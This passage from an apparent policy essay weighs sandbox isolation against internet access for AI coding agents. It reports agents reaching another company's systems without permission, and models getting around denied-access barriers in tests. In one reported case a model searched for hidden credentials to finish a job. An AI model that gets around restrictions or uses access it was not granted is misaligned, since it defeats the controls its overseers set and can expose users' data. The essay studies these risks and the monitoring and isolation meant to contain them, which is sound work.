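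The mode only partly restores the isolation of 2023. Administrators can keep selected apps available and choose which actions each app may take, because some companies can't work without them. Each exception reopens a possible route for data to leave. OpenAI first offered the mode on its Enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June. Individual subscribers who knew about the setting could then strictly limit their own accounts. OpenAI maintained that most users didn't need it.

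On the same day in February, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features, including internet access in Codex. The label appears on the settings screen with an explanation of what the connection changes, what could go wrong and when it is appropriate. It warns users but can't stop an attack. OpenAI wrote that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards have not "fully addressed", and promised to remove a label once security had improved enough for general use. In February 2026, then, OpenAI did not think that training and monitoring had made internet access in Codex safe enough to go without a special warning. Sol and Astra have since raised the standard of resistance considerably, though OpenAI hasn't specified what score would be good enough.

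In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. OpenAI responded with strict controls on its own training and evaluations. When it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it added stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work, and it paused internal projects that didn't yet comply. OpenAI based the new monitoring for Astra's customers on this internal system. It may detect an agent that misuses its connection, but it doesn't change which sites a customer's sandbox can contact. For its own most sensitive work, OpenAI used both isolation and monitoring rather than relying on either alone.

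### When a blocked tool sends people elsewhere

Isolation protects people only while their code runs inside the sandbox. If Claude couldn't install a forecasting library in its hosted container, a manager might save the program and run it on an office laptop, where it would have an open internet connection and access to every file the manager can open. The container held only one spreadsheet. Running the program in a hosted sandbox with a limited connection would be safer than running it on the laptop.

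Some evidence suggests that people look for ways around a block. Code Interpreter's early users uploaded packages by hand, and E2B advertised an alternative with network access. OpenAI itself provided a way around the sandbox for Codex on a user's own machine. When a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access. Users have an obvious reason to approve this when a download fails because the network is off.

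The model may also look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI tested what its models did when they met a barrier, such as a denied-access message. Sol looked for another way to finish the job, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards. In one case, when OpenAI was using Sol internally, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched for hidden login credentials, copied them over and restarted the job. Sol might not have done this if it had been given a legitimate way to reach the files.

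These cases make the argument plausible, but they don't show how many people would move confidential work somewhere less protected after a failed download. Some would give up, ask a colleague or accept a cruder forecast. A provider that relies on this argument should know how often its own users do each of these things.

Even if many people would leave, that justifies only as much access as it takes to keep them. Most complaints about Codex and Code Interpreter were about missing packages, which ChatGPT's container now gets from OpenAI's own package server. A developer who needs a staging server can add that one address to an allowlist. Neither case requires access to the whole internet, and users who never asked for that access gain nothing from having it on by default.
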